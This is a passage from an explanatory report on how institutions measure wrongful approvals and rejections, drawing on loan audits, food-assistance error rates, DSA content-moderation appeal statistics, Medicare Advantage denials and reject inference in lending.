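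A reviewer can check that the borrower's income was correct and the documents were genuine, but not whether the borrower will lose her job in the fourth month. These audits therefore find approvals that broke the lender's rules, but a loan that passes every check can still default.

Sampling a fixed share of loans works badly for small lenders. A lender that makes 200 loans a year and reviews one in ten checks 20 files. If it finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad files could still be as high as 14%, because a lender with that error rate would get a clean sample of 20 about one time in twenty. At the same rate, a lender with 50,000 loans would review 5,000 files, far more than it needs to measure its error rate.

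The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program uses separate samples to check for wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. Each state reinvestigates a random sample of the households that receive benefits, and federal reviewers recheck some of its findings. The state also reviews a sample of cases in which it refused or ended benefits. In fiscal year 2023, the national payment error rate was about 11.7%, with overpayments making up about 10 points and underpayments the rest. The rate adds the two together, so underpayments don't offset overpayments. Many of these errors are wrong amounts paid to households that qualify, so the rate is much higher than the share of households that should have received nothing.

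### What users actually see

The share of approved posts that break the rules may be the wrong measure for a platform, because a threat that nobody sees does less harm than one that reaches a million people. Large platforms therefore sample views instead of posts. Reviewers check a random set of views and work out what share were of content that breaks the rules. Meta calls this share prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate.

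Suppose that in the worked example each of the 85,500 lawful posts gets 100 views and each of the 2,000 wrongly approved posts gets 20. Rule-breaking posts then make up 2.3% of what stays up but only 0.5% of views. If one of the 2,000 gets a million views, their share of posts doesn't change, but their share of views rises to 11%.

Prevalence is usually so small that measuring it takes a large sample. In 2021, YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. A random sample of 1,750 views would contain about three of these. To measure a rate of 0.17% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would need to check some 650,000 views. They can check fewer if they sample more heavily from views that software marks as risky, then weight the results to correct for this. If they sample risky views at ten times the rate of the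 rest, each violation found among the risky views counts a tenth as much as one found elsewhere.

The European Union now requires a figure like this. Under the European Commission's reporting template for the Digital Services Act, platforms must report users' exposure to content that is illegal or against the platform's terms, for example as a percentage of all views. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many views such content gets before they act on it. Measuring this well requires reviewing content that nobody has complained about.

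Prevalence doesn't measure how good a platform's filters are. It can fall because the filters improved, because users posted fewer threats, or because the platform loosened its rules, as Meta did on hateful content in January 2025. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count toward prevalence.

### Recall in the platforms' reports

Recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the platform removes, does describe the filters. The same template includes it, along with precision, the share of removed items that broke the rules, and accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. The first stage in the worked example shows how much these measures can differ.

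| Indicator | Calculation | Result | Files that someone must review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (85,500 + 8,000) / 100,000 | 93.5% | Removals and approvals |
| Precision | 8,000 / 12,500 | 64% | Removals |
| Recall | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% | Removals and approvals |
| False omission rate | 2,000 / 87,500 | 2.3% | Approvals |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures when most posts are lawful. A filter that removed nothing would be 90% accurate here. A random audit of approvals directly estimates the false omission rate, which the template lists among the indicators a platform may describe but doesn't require.

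The instructions for recall are confusing. They list accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each moderation system. One can calculate precision by checking only removed posts, but calculating recall also requires counting the rule-breaking posts that the system missed. Someone who checked only removed posts would get a recall of 100%, because every rule-breaking post among them had been removed.

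A platform has at least three ways to produce a more meaningful number. It could run its filter on a test set of labelled posts, but the result would depend on what the set contains, and new slang is likely to be missing. It could count the misses it has confirmed. In the earlier example of reporters, reports and complaints led the platform to remove 124 posts it had wrongly left up, so it would calculate recall as 8,000 out of 8,124, or 98.5%. This is the ceiling that Agarwal and colleagues describe, and it is far above the true 80%. Or the platform could review a random sample of 1,750 approvals, which would put recall between 75% and 85% if its figure for correct removals is sound.

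So a platform could truthfully report a recall of either 98.5% or 80% for the same filter, depending on the method. Platforms must give details of each indicator and justify choosing it in a separate column, and must describe the method elsewhere. Without these explanations, readers can't compare two platforms' figures, and the platform that searched more thoroughly for its own mistakes could appear worse.

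The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The announcement highlights that readers can now compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, for example on scams or the protection of minors, but it gives no recall figures. Recall can't be calculated from volume alone. A platform that correctly removes 8,000 scams has caught 80% of them if users posted 10,000, but only 10% if users posted 80,000.

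The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy indicators by each official EU language. This could show whether filters miss more in Slovak than in English, as the campaign group digiQ's successful disputes suggest. A single random sample from the whole platform would contain very few posts in the smaller languages, so each language would need its own. At 1,750 approvals per language, reviewers would have to check 42,000 files across the 24 languages.

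### What an audit costs

The earlier calculations found that reviewing randomly chosen approvals is better than reviewing contested rejections only if a wrongful approval is at least about 15 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Choosing approvals by risk lowers this threshold. If 20% of the chosen approvals are wrong and the reviewer makes the same mistakes as before, she should prefer them to contested rejections if a wrongful approval is at least 3.4 times as bad. Once the contested files run out, she should prefer the chosen approvals to uncontested rejections if a wrongful approval is at least 1.05 times as bad.

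She would probably make more mistakes on these files, because rightful approvals with high risk scores look suspicious. If she wrongly overturned 5% of them instead of 1%, the two thresholds would rise only to 3.6 and 1.2. The quality of the risk score matters most.

The comparison is simpler for a lender. Suppose a review costs €40, a bad loan loses €6,000 and a good one earns €400. Reviewing 1,750 random approvals before the bank pays out costs €70,000. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 40 bad loans and wrongly refuses 17 good ones, the bank avoids €192,000 in losses and gives up about €7,000 in profit, for a net gain of around €115,000. But catching 80% would be hard when nobody yet knows who will repay. The bank breaks even if the reviewer catches about a third of the bad loans. Below that, the audit is worthwhile only if what the bank learns from it is worth more than the loss.

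The findings also help balance a model's training data, since successful appeals correct it only toward approval. The risk sample adds up to 350 corrections toward rejection. The random sample adds only 40, but they show the model's typical mistakes, including those that no risk score would have flagged.

### Reading files that nobody complained about

Someone who appeals asks the institution to look at her case again, but a person whose loan was approved or whose post stayed up has not. This hardly matters for public posts, which anyone can already read. Checking an approved disability claim, however, means reading a stranger's medical records, and checking posts in a private group means reading messages that the members thought only they would see.

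Sampling keeps the intrusion small. In the worked example, a reviewer doing a random audit opens only one approved file in 50. An institution can also remove names before the reviewer sees the file, as long as the decision doesn't depend on them. If the audit only measures errors, the reviewer never needs to learn whose file it was.

A risk-based audit is harder to defend on this ground. It picks some people repeatedly, and if the score rates claimants from one district as risky, their approved claims will get more scrutiny than those of equally qualified claimants elsewhere. The audit will then find more errors there, which could raise the district's risk score further. A random sample also guards against this, because it shows whether the district's error rate is really higher.

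The Digital Services Act rules out a general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post. An audit of a small sample is much less than general monitoring, and the Commission's requirement to measure exposure already depends on platforms reviewing some content without a complaint. But if a regulator kept demanding larger samples in every language, it would eventually have to decide when an audit becomes general monitoring.

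### Taking back an approval

Reversing an approval is worse for the person than refusing them at the start. Someone who has received a loan may have signed a lease, and someone on a disability benefit may have given up looking for work.

American disability law has tried this in two ways, with very different results. The 1980 amendments required officials to review new approvals before payment, and to re-examine existing recipients at least every three years unless their disability was permanent. The Social Security Administration treats the reaction to the second kind of review as the background to its history of the 1984 reform. The Senate Finance Committee's *Social Security Disability Amendments of 1984* (1984) reported on a bill that would require evidence of medical improvement before officials ended a benefit. The bill would also give recipients the right to appear in person before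 that decision and to keep receiving payments while they appealed.

The review before payment survived and now covers half of all approvals. It has an advantage over the periodic reviews, because the claimant hasn't yet come to depend on the money. But he has to wait for a decision he thought he had, and may then have to appeal.

Timing matters even more in European lending, where an audit after signing generally can't undo a loan that the bank granted by honest mistake. The bank can still use the audit to measure errors and improve its model. In the United States, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, can make a lender buy back a loan if an audit shows that the loan broke the rules. The lender then pays for its own mistake, and the borrower keeps the house and the same loan.

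An institution can also decide in advance that an audit won't change any outcome, as with Colorado's appeals against acquittals. This works well for a random sample, which finds few errors anyway. It makes less sense in moderation, because someone who posts a threat isn't entitled to keep it up, even after a month, and leaving it up would be hard to explain to the councillor.

### Pressure to refuse

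Auditing only approvals may tempt officials to refuse, just as reviewing decisions only when someone complains tempts them to approve. The officer in the earlier example cares only about avoiding reversal, and appeals overturn 24% of her wrongful rejections. When reviewers checked 1% of approvals, she was safer approving almost anyone. If they check 51%, as Social Security does, and catch every error they see, she is safer refusing anyone who is less than 68% likely to deserve approval. With these figures, checking 24% of approvals would make her wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections equally likely to be reversed, so she would have no reason to lean either way.

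The right share of approvals to check therefore depends on how well appeals work. Where wrongly refused people rarely appeal, a large audit of approvals pushes staff toward refusal, and the resulting mistakes are rarely corrected. In disability claims, the savings add to the pressure because the agency can put a dollar figure on each benefit it stops, but its annual report has no matching figure for people whom the states wrongly refused.

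Food assistance has the same weakness despite its two samples. States can owe the federal government money if their payment errors stay too high, but not if their error rate for refusals is high. A state official who must reduce payment errors could ask applicants for more documents, which would prevent some overpayments but also turn away families who qualify and can't find the right payslip.

Sampling rejections as well as approvals, as the FHA does and the Senate committee proposed in 1979, would help only if managers treated the two kinds of error alike. In the worked example, 36% of all rejections are wrong, so a random sample of 1,750 would contain about 630 wrongful ones. An institution that published that rate next to the 2.3% for approvals would find it hard to argue that its staff were too generous. But it would also need to compare totals, since the rates represent 4,500 wrongful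 rejections and 2,000 wrongful approvals.

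## Do appeals find the wrongful rejections?

An institution could estimate how many of its rejections are wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. Platforms and health insurers publish far more about appeals than about such reviews, so most of the evidence on wrongful rejections comes from cases where people appealed.

In the formula r(1 − aw·c), aw is the chance that a wrongly rejected person appeals and c is the chance that the reviewer then recognises the mistake, so appeals correct a share aw·c of wrongful rejections. In the worked example this share is 24%. Perfect reviewers would raise it only to 30%, because 70% of the wrongly rejected people never appeal.

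### Why 64% of appeals succeed when 36% of rejections are wrong

Let w be the share of all rejections that are wrong. The reversal rate is then

(w·aw·c + (1 − w)·ar·e) / (w·aw + (1 − w)·ar).

The denominator counts everyone who appeals, and the numerator counts those who win. In the worked example, w is 36%, so the reversal rate is (0.0864 + 0.0032) / (0.108 + 0.032), or 64%. The reversal rate is higher than the error rate because wrongly rejected people are six times as likely to appeal as rightly rejected ones.

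The next table keeps the same reviewer, who reverses 80% of wrong rejections and 10% of right ones, and changes the other quantities.

| Rejections that are wrong | Wrongly rejected people who appeal | Rightly rejected people who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 30% | 5% | 64% |
| 36% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| 36% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 30% | 5% | 18% |

An institution that gets 36% of its rejections wrong can report almost the same reversal rate as one that gets 2% wrong, if the people it wrongly rejects seldom appeal and the people it rightly rejects often do.

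### The platforms' totals

The European Commission's total is still the largest published, with 30% of 165 million contested decisions reversed. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's analysis on a personal website, adds up the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. The Commission published its total in mid-February 2026, before those reports were due, so the two totals probably cover mostly different decisions.

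| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Maynard puts the share of contested removals that large social platforms reverse between 30% and 46%. This is consistent with Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which reports that Meta restored 35% of the posts whose removal users contested in the first half of 2025. All these figures come from the platforms themselves.

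Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing the Act provides to a self-graded error rate. But SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate doesn't mean that nearly all its removals were wrong. Sellers know what they are selling and lose money while a listing is down, so they may appeal mainly when they can prove their case. YouTube's 9.6% could mean that its removals are mostly right, that many people with bad cases appeal, or that its reviewers rarely change their minds. YouTube suspended 1.5 million users for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same period, which suggests many bad cases, although YouTube also decides which complaints are unfounded.

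The totals also depend on whose complaints they include. On Facebook, people whose posts Meta had removed filed 2.3 million complaints, and people who had reported a post that Meta left up filed 1.9 million. Only 9.8% of the reporters' complaints led to a removal. The combined reversal rate is 23%, which is higher than the rate for reporters and lower than the rate for people whose posts were removed.

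Maynard counts only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, and 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision went against the platform. Some of those were probably wins by default, which made up most of Appeals Centre Europe's rulings in the year to March 2026. In the following six months, the Centre overturned around 75% of the decisions it reviewed, according to Anews' *Social media platforms fail to remove reported scams, EU report finds* (2026). People who persist after losing once are an unusual group, so neither success rate can be used to estimate how often ordinary removals are wrong.

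### How many Facebook removals people contest

The share of rejected people who appeal is the number of complaints divided by the number of rejections. Meta's report gives both numbers for Facebook users in the European Union. The resulting figures are approximate, because some of the complaints and restored posts relate to removals from earlier periods.

| Facebook, January to June 2025 | Removed by software | Contested | Reversed, of those contested | Reversed, of all removals |
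|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary posts | 81% | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 54% | 24% | 54% | 12.8% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Spam | 99% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Marketplace listings | 52% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0.1% |
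| Closed accounts | 97% | 3.5% | 23% | 0.8% |

The reversal rate reveals little by itself. Users nearly always won when they contested removals on cybersecurity grounds and nearly always lost over hateful conduct, yet Meta ended up restoring 2.5% of what it had removed in each category, because users contested few of the cybersecurity removals and a fifth of those for hateful conduct.

If a filter removes a mother's breastfeeding photograph, her case would belong in the nudity row. One in seven people whose posts are removed for nudity appeals, and more than half of those who appeal get the post back.

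People seem to appeal more when they have more to lose. Meta closed 106 million accounts for what it calls account integrity, and their owners contested 2.7% of those closures. Of the 2.4 million accounts it closed for other reasons, owners contested about 40%, and Meta restored about a third of the contested accounts. Sellers appealed only 1.4% of decisions against Marketplace listings, which they can often post again. Shavell's model predicts this pattern when the benefit of appealing differs but the effort is about the same.

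### Estimating how many wrongful removals appeals correct

The reversal figures can't show what share of wrongful removals appeals correct. Calculating that share requires an error rate that doesn't depend on who appeals, which Meta has begun to publish. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff sample the content Meta acted on and label each item as breaking the rules or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements.

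Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and estimates that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026.

Suppose 9% of the 23.8 million posts Meta removed from Facebook in the EU complied with its rules. That would be about 2.1 million wrongful removals, and Meta restored 786,000 posts after complaints. Even if every restored post had been removed by mistake, appeals would have corrected only 37% of the wrongful removals, so aw·c is at most 37%.

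Separating aw from c requires an assumption about how often reviewers reverse wrong and right removals. If they reverse 80% of wrong removals and 10% of right ones, as in the worked example, then the 9.5% appeal rate and the 35% reversal rate imply that about 37% of wrongly removed users appeal and about 7% of rightly removed ones do. The worked example's invented figures were 30% and 5%. Some of the restored posts would then have been rightly removed, and aw·c would be 30%.

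These figures lend some support to Shavell's claim that appeals sort cases. If users were equally likely to appeal right and wrong removals, only 9% of contested removals would be wrong. Meta could then reach a 35% reversal rate only by restoring at least 28% of the contested posts it had rightly removed. Either users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal much more often, or Meta's reviewers restore many posts that break its rules.

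The 9% is the weakest part of the estimate. It is a worldwide figure for a later period, and Meta says its measurement covers most but not all enforcement actions. Meta also reports the share of automated removals that it later restored in each EU language. The rates run from 5.9% in Slovenian to 20.6% in Spanish, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. Meta cautions that not all restored posts had been removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored. But if the Italian restorations were correct, at least 23% of automated removals in Italian were wrong, more than twice the worldwide rate. If the true rate across the EU were 20%, appeals would have corrected only about a sixth of the mistakes.

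A low rate for a language also does not mean that the filter works well in it. Slovenian users may see fewer wrongful removals than Italian users, or they may see as many and complain less. If Meta published the filter's precision by language, measured on its labelled samples, readers could tell which explanation is right.

All 24 language rates are above 3.3%, the share of removals that Meta restored after complaints. The two sets of posts may differ, but Meta may also restore posts that nobody appealed. It monitors how often users appeal each automated tool's decisions and how often they win. When the figures for one banned image look abnormal, its staff check whether the image belongs on the list of banned material. If Meta then restored every copy, one person's appeal would help everyone else who had posted the image. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each wrongful removal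 needs its own appeal. When a filter repeats an error thousands of times, a small aw could be enough to get it corrected.

TikTok's figures are harder to reconcile. According to the trade site Global Dating Insights, later checks found that 97.6% of TikTok's automated decisions were correct, yet TikTok reversed its decision in 46% of the complaints it ruled on. Assuming the same reviewer as before, both can be true only if wrongly removed users are more than 40 times as likely to appeal as rightly removed ones. People who post obvious violations may not bother to complain. But the later checks may also have missed some of the software's mistakes, the reviewers may have been too generous to users, or the two figures may cover different decisions.

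### Denied treatment in Medicare Advantage

A refused medical treatment usually matters more to a person than a removed post, so we might expect nearly everyone with a good case to appeal. Medicare is the American public health insurance for older and disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Some use artificial intelligence to review the requests.

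*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million of those requests in whole or in part. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore overturned, at least partly, about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total, while about 3.6 million were never appealed.

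Without a sample of the uncontested denials, aw could have almost any value. The table assumes that every reversal was right and that insurers upheld only sound denials, and varies the share of uncontested denials that were wrong.

| Uncontested denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 100% |
| 20% | 27% | 34% |
| 40% | 45% | 21% |
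| 81%, as among contested denials | 81% | 11.5% |

The trend in appeals offers some evidence about which row is closest. The share of denials that led to an appeal rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed denials in each of those years. If the patients with the strongest cases had already been appealing, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the reversal rate. The rate stayed about as high, so there are probably many more unappealed denials that insurers would reverse. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the mix of treatments and insurers also changed over those years.

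Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan's members appealed 1.6% of denials, and 51% of those appeals succeeded. CVS Health had the highest appeal rate, at 19.9%, and Centene the highest reversal rate, at 95.5%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may know better than outside doctors which requests Kaiser will accept. That could explain both of its low rates even if Kaiser judges individual requests no more accurately than other insurers do.

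Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for few services. Patients or providers appealed 6.4% of its denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of medical equipment denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. The equipment figures resemble those for cybersecurity removals on Facebook, where few people object but those who do are usually right.

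KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the appeal supplied a document missing from the first request. Agarwal and colleagues judge a decision on the same evidence, so such a denial was not a mistake by their definition, although the patient still waited for care that the insurer should cover. A high reversal rate may therefore mainly reflect more complete files on appeal, rather than how carefully reviewers read.

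### People who don't appeal

The reasons people give for not appealing mostly concern the procedure rather than the strength of their case. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how, and others thought nobody would reply. Their pessimism may have been reasonable, since some people who did appeal never heard back.

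In that survey, 44% of respondents had appealed, whereas Facebook users contested only 9.5% of removals. Someone who appeals one removal out of ten counts as an appellant in the survey, but Facebook's figure includes the nine removals they didn't contest. People who care enough about moderation to answer a survey may also be more likely to appeal. The survey is therefore better evidence on why people give up than on how many do.

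Many insured people, including some on Medicare, were also confused by their coverage and didn't know how to file an appeal, according to a KFF survey summarized in *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, by the vendor Sun Knowledge.

People may also be unable to tell whether the decision was wrong. Lyons and colleagues cite the case of teachers in Houston whose school district used software to score their performance and dismissed several of them because of their scores. The company that made the software kept its method secret, so the teachers couldn't check it. Twelve teachers and their union successfully argued in court that this denied them a meaningful chance to challenge the dismissals. Shavell's argument fails in such a case because a teacher knows how she teaches but not how the software turned her pupils' test results into a score,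 so she can't tell whether the score contains an error.

These obstacles lower aw without improving the sorting. A fee deters people with weak cases more than those with strong ones, but not knowing that a form exists keeps both from appealing. In the worked example, telling everyone how to appeal might double both appeal rates. The stage would then correct 2,160 wrongful rejections instead of 1,080 and add 80 wrongful approvals instead of 40, while the reversal rate stayed at 64%. An institution that tracked only that rate would miss the improvement.

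It is hard to tell from published totals whether some groups appeal less than others. The US government has not collected Medicare Advantage data by type of service or plan. It is piloting the collection of more detailed data in 2026, which KFF expects to help show whether some patients face a heavier burden than others.

### What the reviewer has to go on

The applicant with the settled debt wins his appeal because he can send the bank a letter. According to EUbusiness, the European Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 were that appeals on Facebook and Instagram did not seem to let users explain themselves or supply evidence. Someone who had quoted a threat in order to condemn it could not have pointed that out, and reviewers would have had little to go on beyond the post itself.

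Meta has since agreed to change this. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users will be able to write an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files.

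This should raise c, especially for posts whose meaning depends on context. Hateful conduct is the obvious category to check, since users contested 21% of those removals and won 12% of the appeals. The reversal rate should rise if many of the lost appeals involved quotations, jokes or slang that the reviewer misread, but the text box will make little difference if many of those removals were sound. The rate could also rise because people learn to write convincing excuses, which would raise e. Only a check of the restored posts could distinguish the two causes.

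In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), the journalist Ströbele Romero (2026) counts unjustified account bans among the problems that the commitments leave unsolved. Meta restored 862,000 Facebook accounts in the EU after complaints in the first half of 2025, and their owners had no access to Facebook while they waited.

### Will a reviewer contradict the machine?

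Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act bans deciding complaints by software alone and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. The ban addresses the risk that a second algorithm might repeat the first one's decision, a risk Lyons and colleagues raise as a question for designers. In the formula, c is zero for a filter that rechecks its own removals with the same model and the same data.

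The paragraph requires supervision, which doesn't have to mean reading every file, so a platform might let software propose an answer and have a person approve it. The paragraph also doesn't require the platform to hide the first decision from the reviewer. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta decided half of all complaints within 0.9 hours. A moderator can judge a single photograph properly in far less time than that, so the speed doesn't show whether anyone looked closely.

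A human reviewer may also defer to the filter. She sees that it classed a post as hateful, knows that it is right nine times out of ten, and has hundreds of complaints left to read. Agreeing with it takes less effort than disagreeing and is, on average, the safer guess. But the filter is wrong much more often about appealed posts than about posts in general, so its overall record is a poor guide to whether it was right about an appealed post.

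If the reviewer in the worked example confirms half of the contested rejections without forming her own view and judges the other half as before, c falls from 80% to 40% and e from 10% to 5%. She corrects 540 wrongful rejections instead of 1,080, and the reversal rate falls from 64% to 32%. An outsider who saw that fall might conclude that the first stage had become more accurate, when appeal review had got worse.

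Facebook's figures are some evidence that reviewers do not simply defer to software. Software made 94% of the removals for nudity, and users who contested them won 55% of the time. It made only 15% of the removals for bullying, and users who contested those won 17% of the time. If reviewers simply confirmed the software's decisions, users would win less often on nudity than on bullying. But it is easier to judge whether a photograph shows nudity than whether a remark is bullying. Human moderators may also make fewer clear mistakes, or reviewers may be reluctant to overrule a colleague. Reviewers can also reverse half of the contested removals and still miss many other mistakes because they trust the software.

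A platform could measure deference directly by giving reviewers contested posts and showing the filter's verdict to a random half of the reviewers. If the reviewers who don't see the verdict restore 50% of the posts and those who do restore 35%, the difference is the effect of seeing it. The platform would still need careful labels, like those Meta uses for precision, to know which of the additional restored posts should have been restored. If it labeled a sample of contested removals this way, it could calculate c and e, and if it also labeled a sample of uncontested ones, it could calculate aw.

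## Do wrongful approvals come to light without an appeal?

In the worked example, the first stage wrongly approves 2,000 cases that no appeal from a rejected person can reach. This matters less if those cases come to light in some other way, which is most likely in lending. A borrower who shouldn't have had a loan stops paying, and the lender notices whether or not anyone complains.

The lender has no such way of learning about people it wrongly refused. The man with the settled debt would have repaid, but the lender turned him down, so it has no payments to look at.

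### Outcomes for some applicants only

Researchers call this problem selective labels. A label is the true outcome a model learns from, and the labels are selective because the decision determines which cases have one. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* treats lending and criminal justice as instances of the problem. A court can see whether the defendants it releases before trial commit new crimes, but not whether the ones it detains would have.

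*Hidden Tails* (2026), a paper on estimating risk from such data, uses applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender.

| LendingClub, 2012 | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan granted | 44,723 | 8,644 | 53,367 |
| Application refused | Unknown | Unknown | 337,277 |

Sixteen percent of the loans went bad. If the refused applicants would have repaid as often as the borrowers did, LendingClub turned away about 283,000 people who would have repaid. If none would have repaid, that number is zero. Both extremes are implausible, but the repayment records can't rule out either.

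LendingClub recorded the amount each refused applicant asked for, but for borrowers it recorded the amount after any reduction by its credit department. A researcher who matches the two groups on loan size may therefore be matching a requested amount with an approved one.

### Why a mistaken refusal can last longer

The bank from earlier calculations loses €6,000 on a bad loan and earns €400 on a good one, so it breaks even when 400 out of 6,400 borrowers default, or 6.25%. Suppose it tries lending to 50 people who have recently changed jobs, and that 5% of this group default in the long run, so the bank should lend to them. There is a 24% chance that four or more of the 50 default. The bank would then see a default rate of at least 8% and might stop lending to the group. If it does, it gets no more data about them and never finds out that it was unlucky.

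Now suppose that 10% of the group default in the long run. There is a 25% chance that three or fewer of the first 50 do, in which case the bank keeps lending. The next few hundred loans will then almost certainly show that the group is a bad risk.

Missed payments therefore let the bank correct its mistakes about people it lends to, but not about people it refuses. An appeal can supply some of the missing information. If a job-changer wins her appeal and repays, the bank learns a little about others like her, although people who win appeals may be more likely to repay than people who don't.

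Banks often refuse people who would have repaid, even when they assess applications carefully. If 7% of a group default, lending to 100 of them earns €37,200 from the 93 who repay and loses €42,000 on the other seven. The bank therefore refuses all 100, and 93 of those refusals are false rejections even though it has read every file correctly. A reviewer on appeal could correct a file that listed a settled debt as unpaid, but if the files are accurate, she can't tell which seven people would default.

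A default doesn't prove that the loan was a mistake. If a bank lends to people with a 5% risk of default, it should expect five defaults in every hundred loans. Agarwal and colleagues judge a decision on the evidence available when it was made, and by that standard none of the five is an error. Missed payments reveal every false approval only if the definition of a false approval includes reasonable loans that failed through bad luck.

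### Estimating how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. In the simplest, the lender trains a model on its past borrowers and uses it to score the people it refused. It labels those with poor scores as defaulters and the rest as repayers, then trains a new model on everyone. The weakness of this method is that it treats the first model's guesses as facts.

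Another method, parcelling, assumes that refused applicants are riskier than their scores suggest. If 10% of borrowers in a score band defaulted, the lender might assume that 15% of refused applicants in that band would have defaulted, and randomly label 15% of them as defaulters. A third method uses only the actual outcomes of accepted borrowers and gives more weight to those who resemble refused applicants, so a barely accepted borrower counts for more than a safe one.

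Weighting borrowers in this way assumes that refused applicants would repay as often as borrowers whose files look the same. This is reasonable if software alone made the decisions from those files. It fails if a loan officer refused people for a reason missing from the data, such as a court judgment over a debt. Parcelling can allow for such hidden reasons, but only if the lender guesses correctly how much riskier the refused applicants are. Crook and Banasik tested an assumption of this kind in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions, according to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated trading that reviews this research.

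A lender can also look at how refused applicants handled other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses credit records to follow applicants whether or not the lender approved them. If the man with the settled debt keeps up his card payments for the next two years, the refusal was probably a mistake. A lender learns little this way about people who have no other credit, and someone who manages a small card bill might still fail to repay a large loan.

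Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2017 to use disagreement between decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications assigned at random. The strict officer approves 600, of which 30 default, and the lenient one approves 700, of which 50 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, her extra 100 loans brought 20 extra defaults, so about 80% of the applicants they disagree on would have repaid. The method can't estimate repayment among the 300 applicants in each thousand whom both would refuse, and it won't work if one model makes every decision.

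### What happened when lenders approved people they would have refused

The most direct way to test a refusal is to grant the loan anyway and see whether the borrower repays. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three consecutive months behind. Of the 39,579 loans Monedo approved in the ordinary way, 39% went bad.

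Monedo historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the random sample represents all its applicants, the two default rates determine how the refused ones would have behaved. With a share *a* accepted and a default rate *b* among the refused,

66% = *a* · 39% + (1 − *a*) · *b*.

The table solves this for three acceptance rates and works out the first stage's two error rates, r and f in the earlier formulas.

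| Applicants accepted | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Good applicants refused (r) | Bad applicants accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 64% | 12% |
| 30% | 22% | 46% | 18% |
| 40% | 16% | 28% | 24% |

Most of Monedo's refusals were right, but it turned away between a quarter and two-thirds of the people who would have repaid. These figures are rough because the accepted loans and the random sample may come from different periods. The researchers' data can't supply a better acceptance rate, because it has more accepted than refused applications, which, taken at face value, would mean that more than 100% of refused applicants would default.

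Kozodoi and colleagues then used the random loans to test reject inference methods. If a lender had approved the 20% to 40% of applicants rated safest by a model trained only on past borrowers, 23.9% of the loans would have gone bad. Their own method, which adds outcomes for a few carefully chosen refusals, reduced this to 22.1%. Assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted raised it to 31.4%. Several established methods did no better than ignoring the refused applicants.

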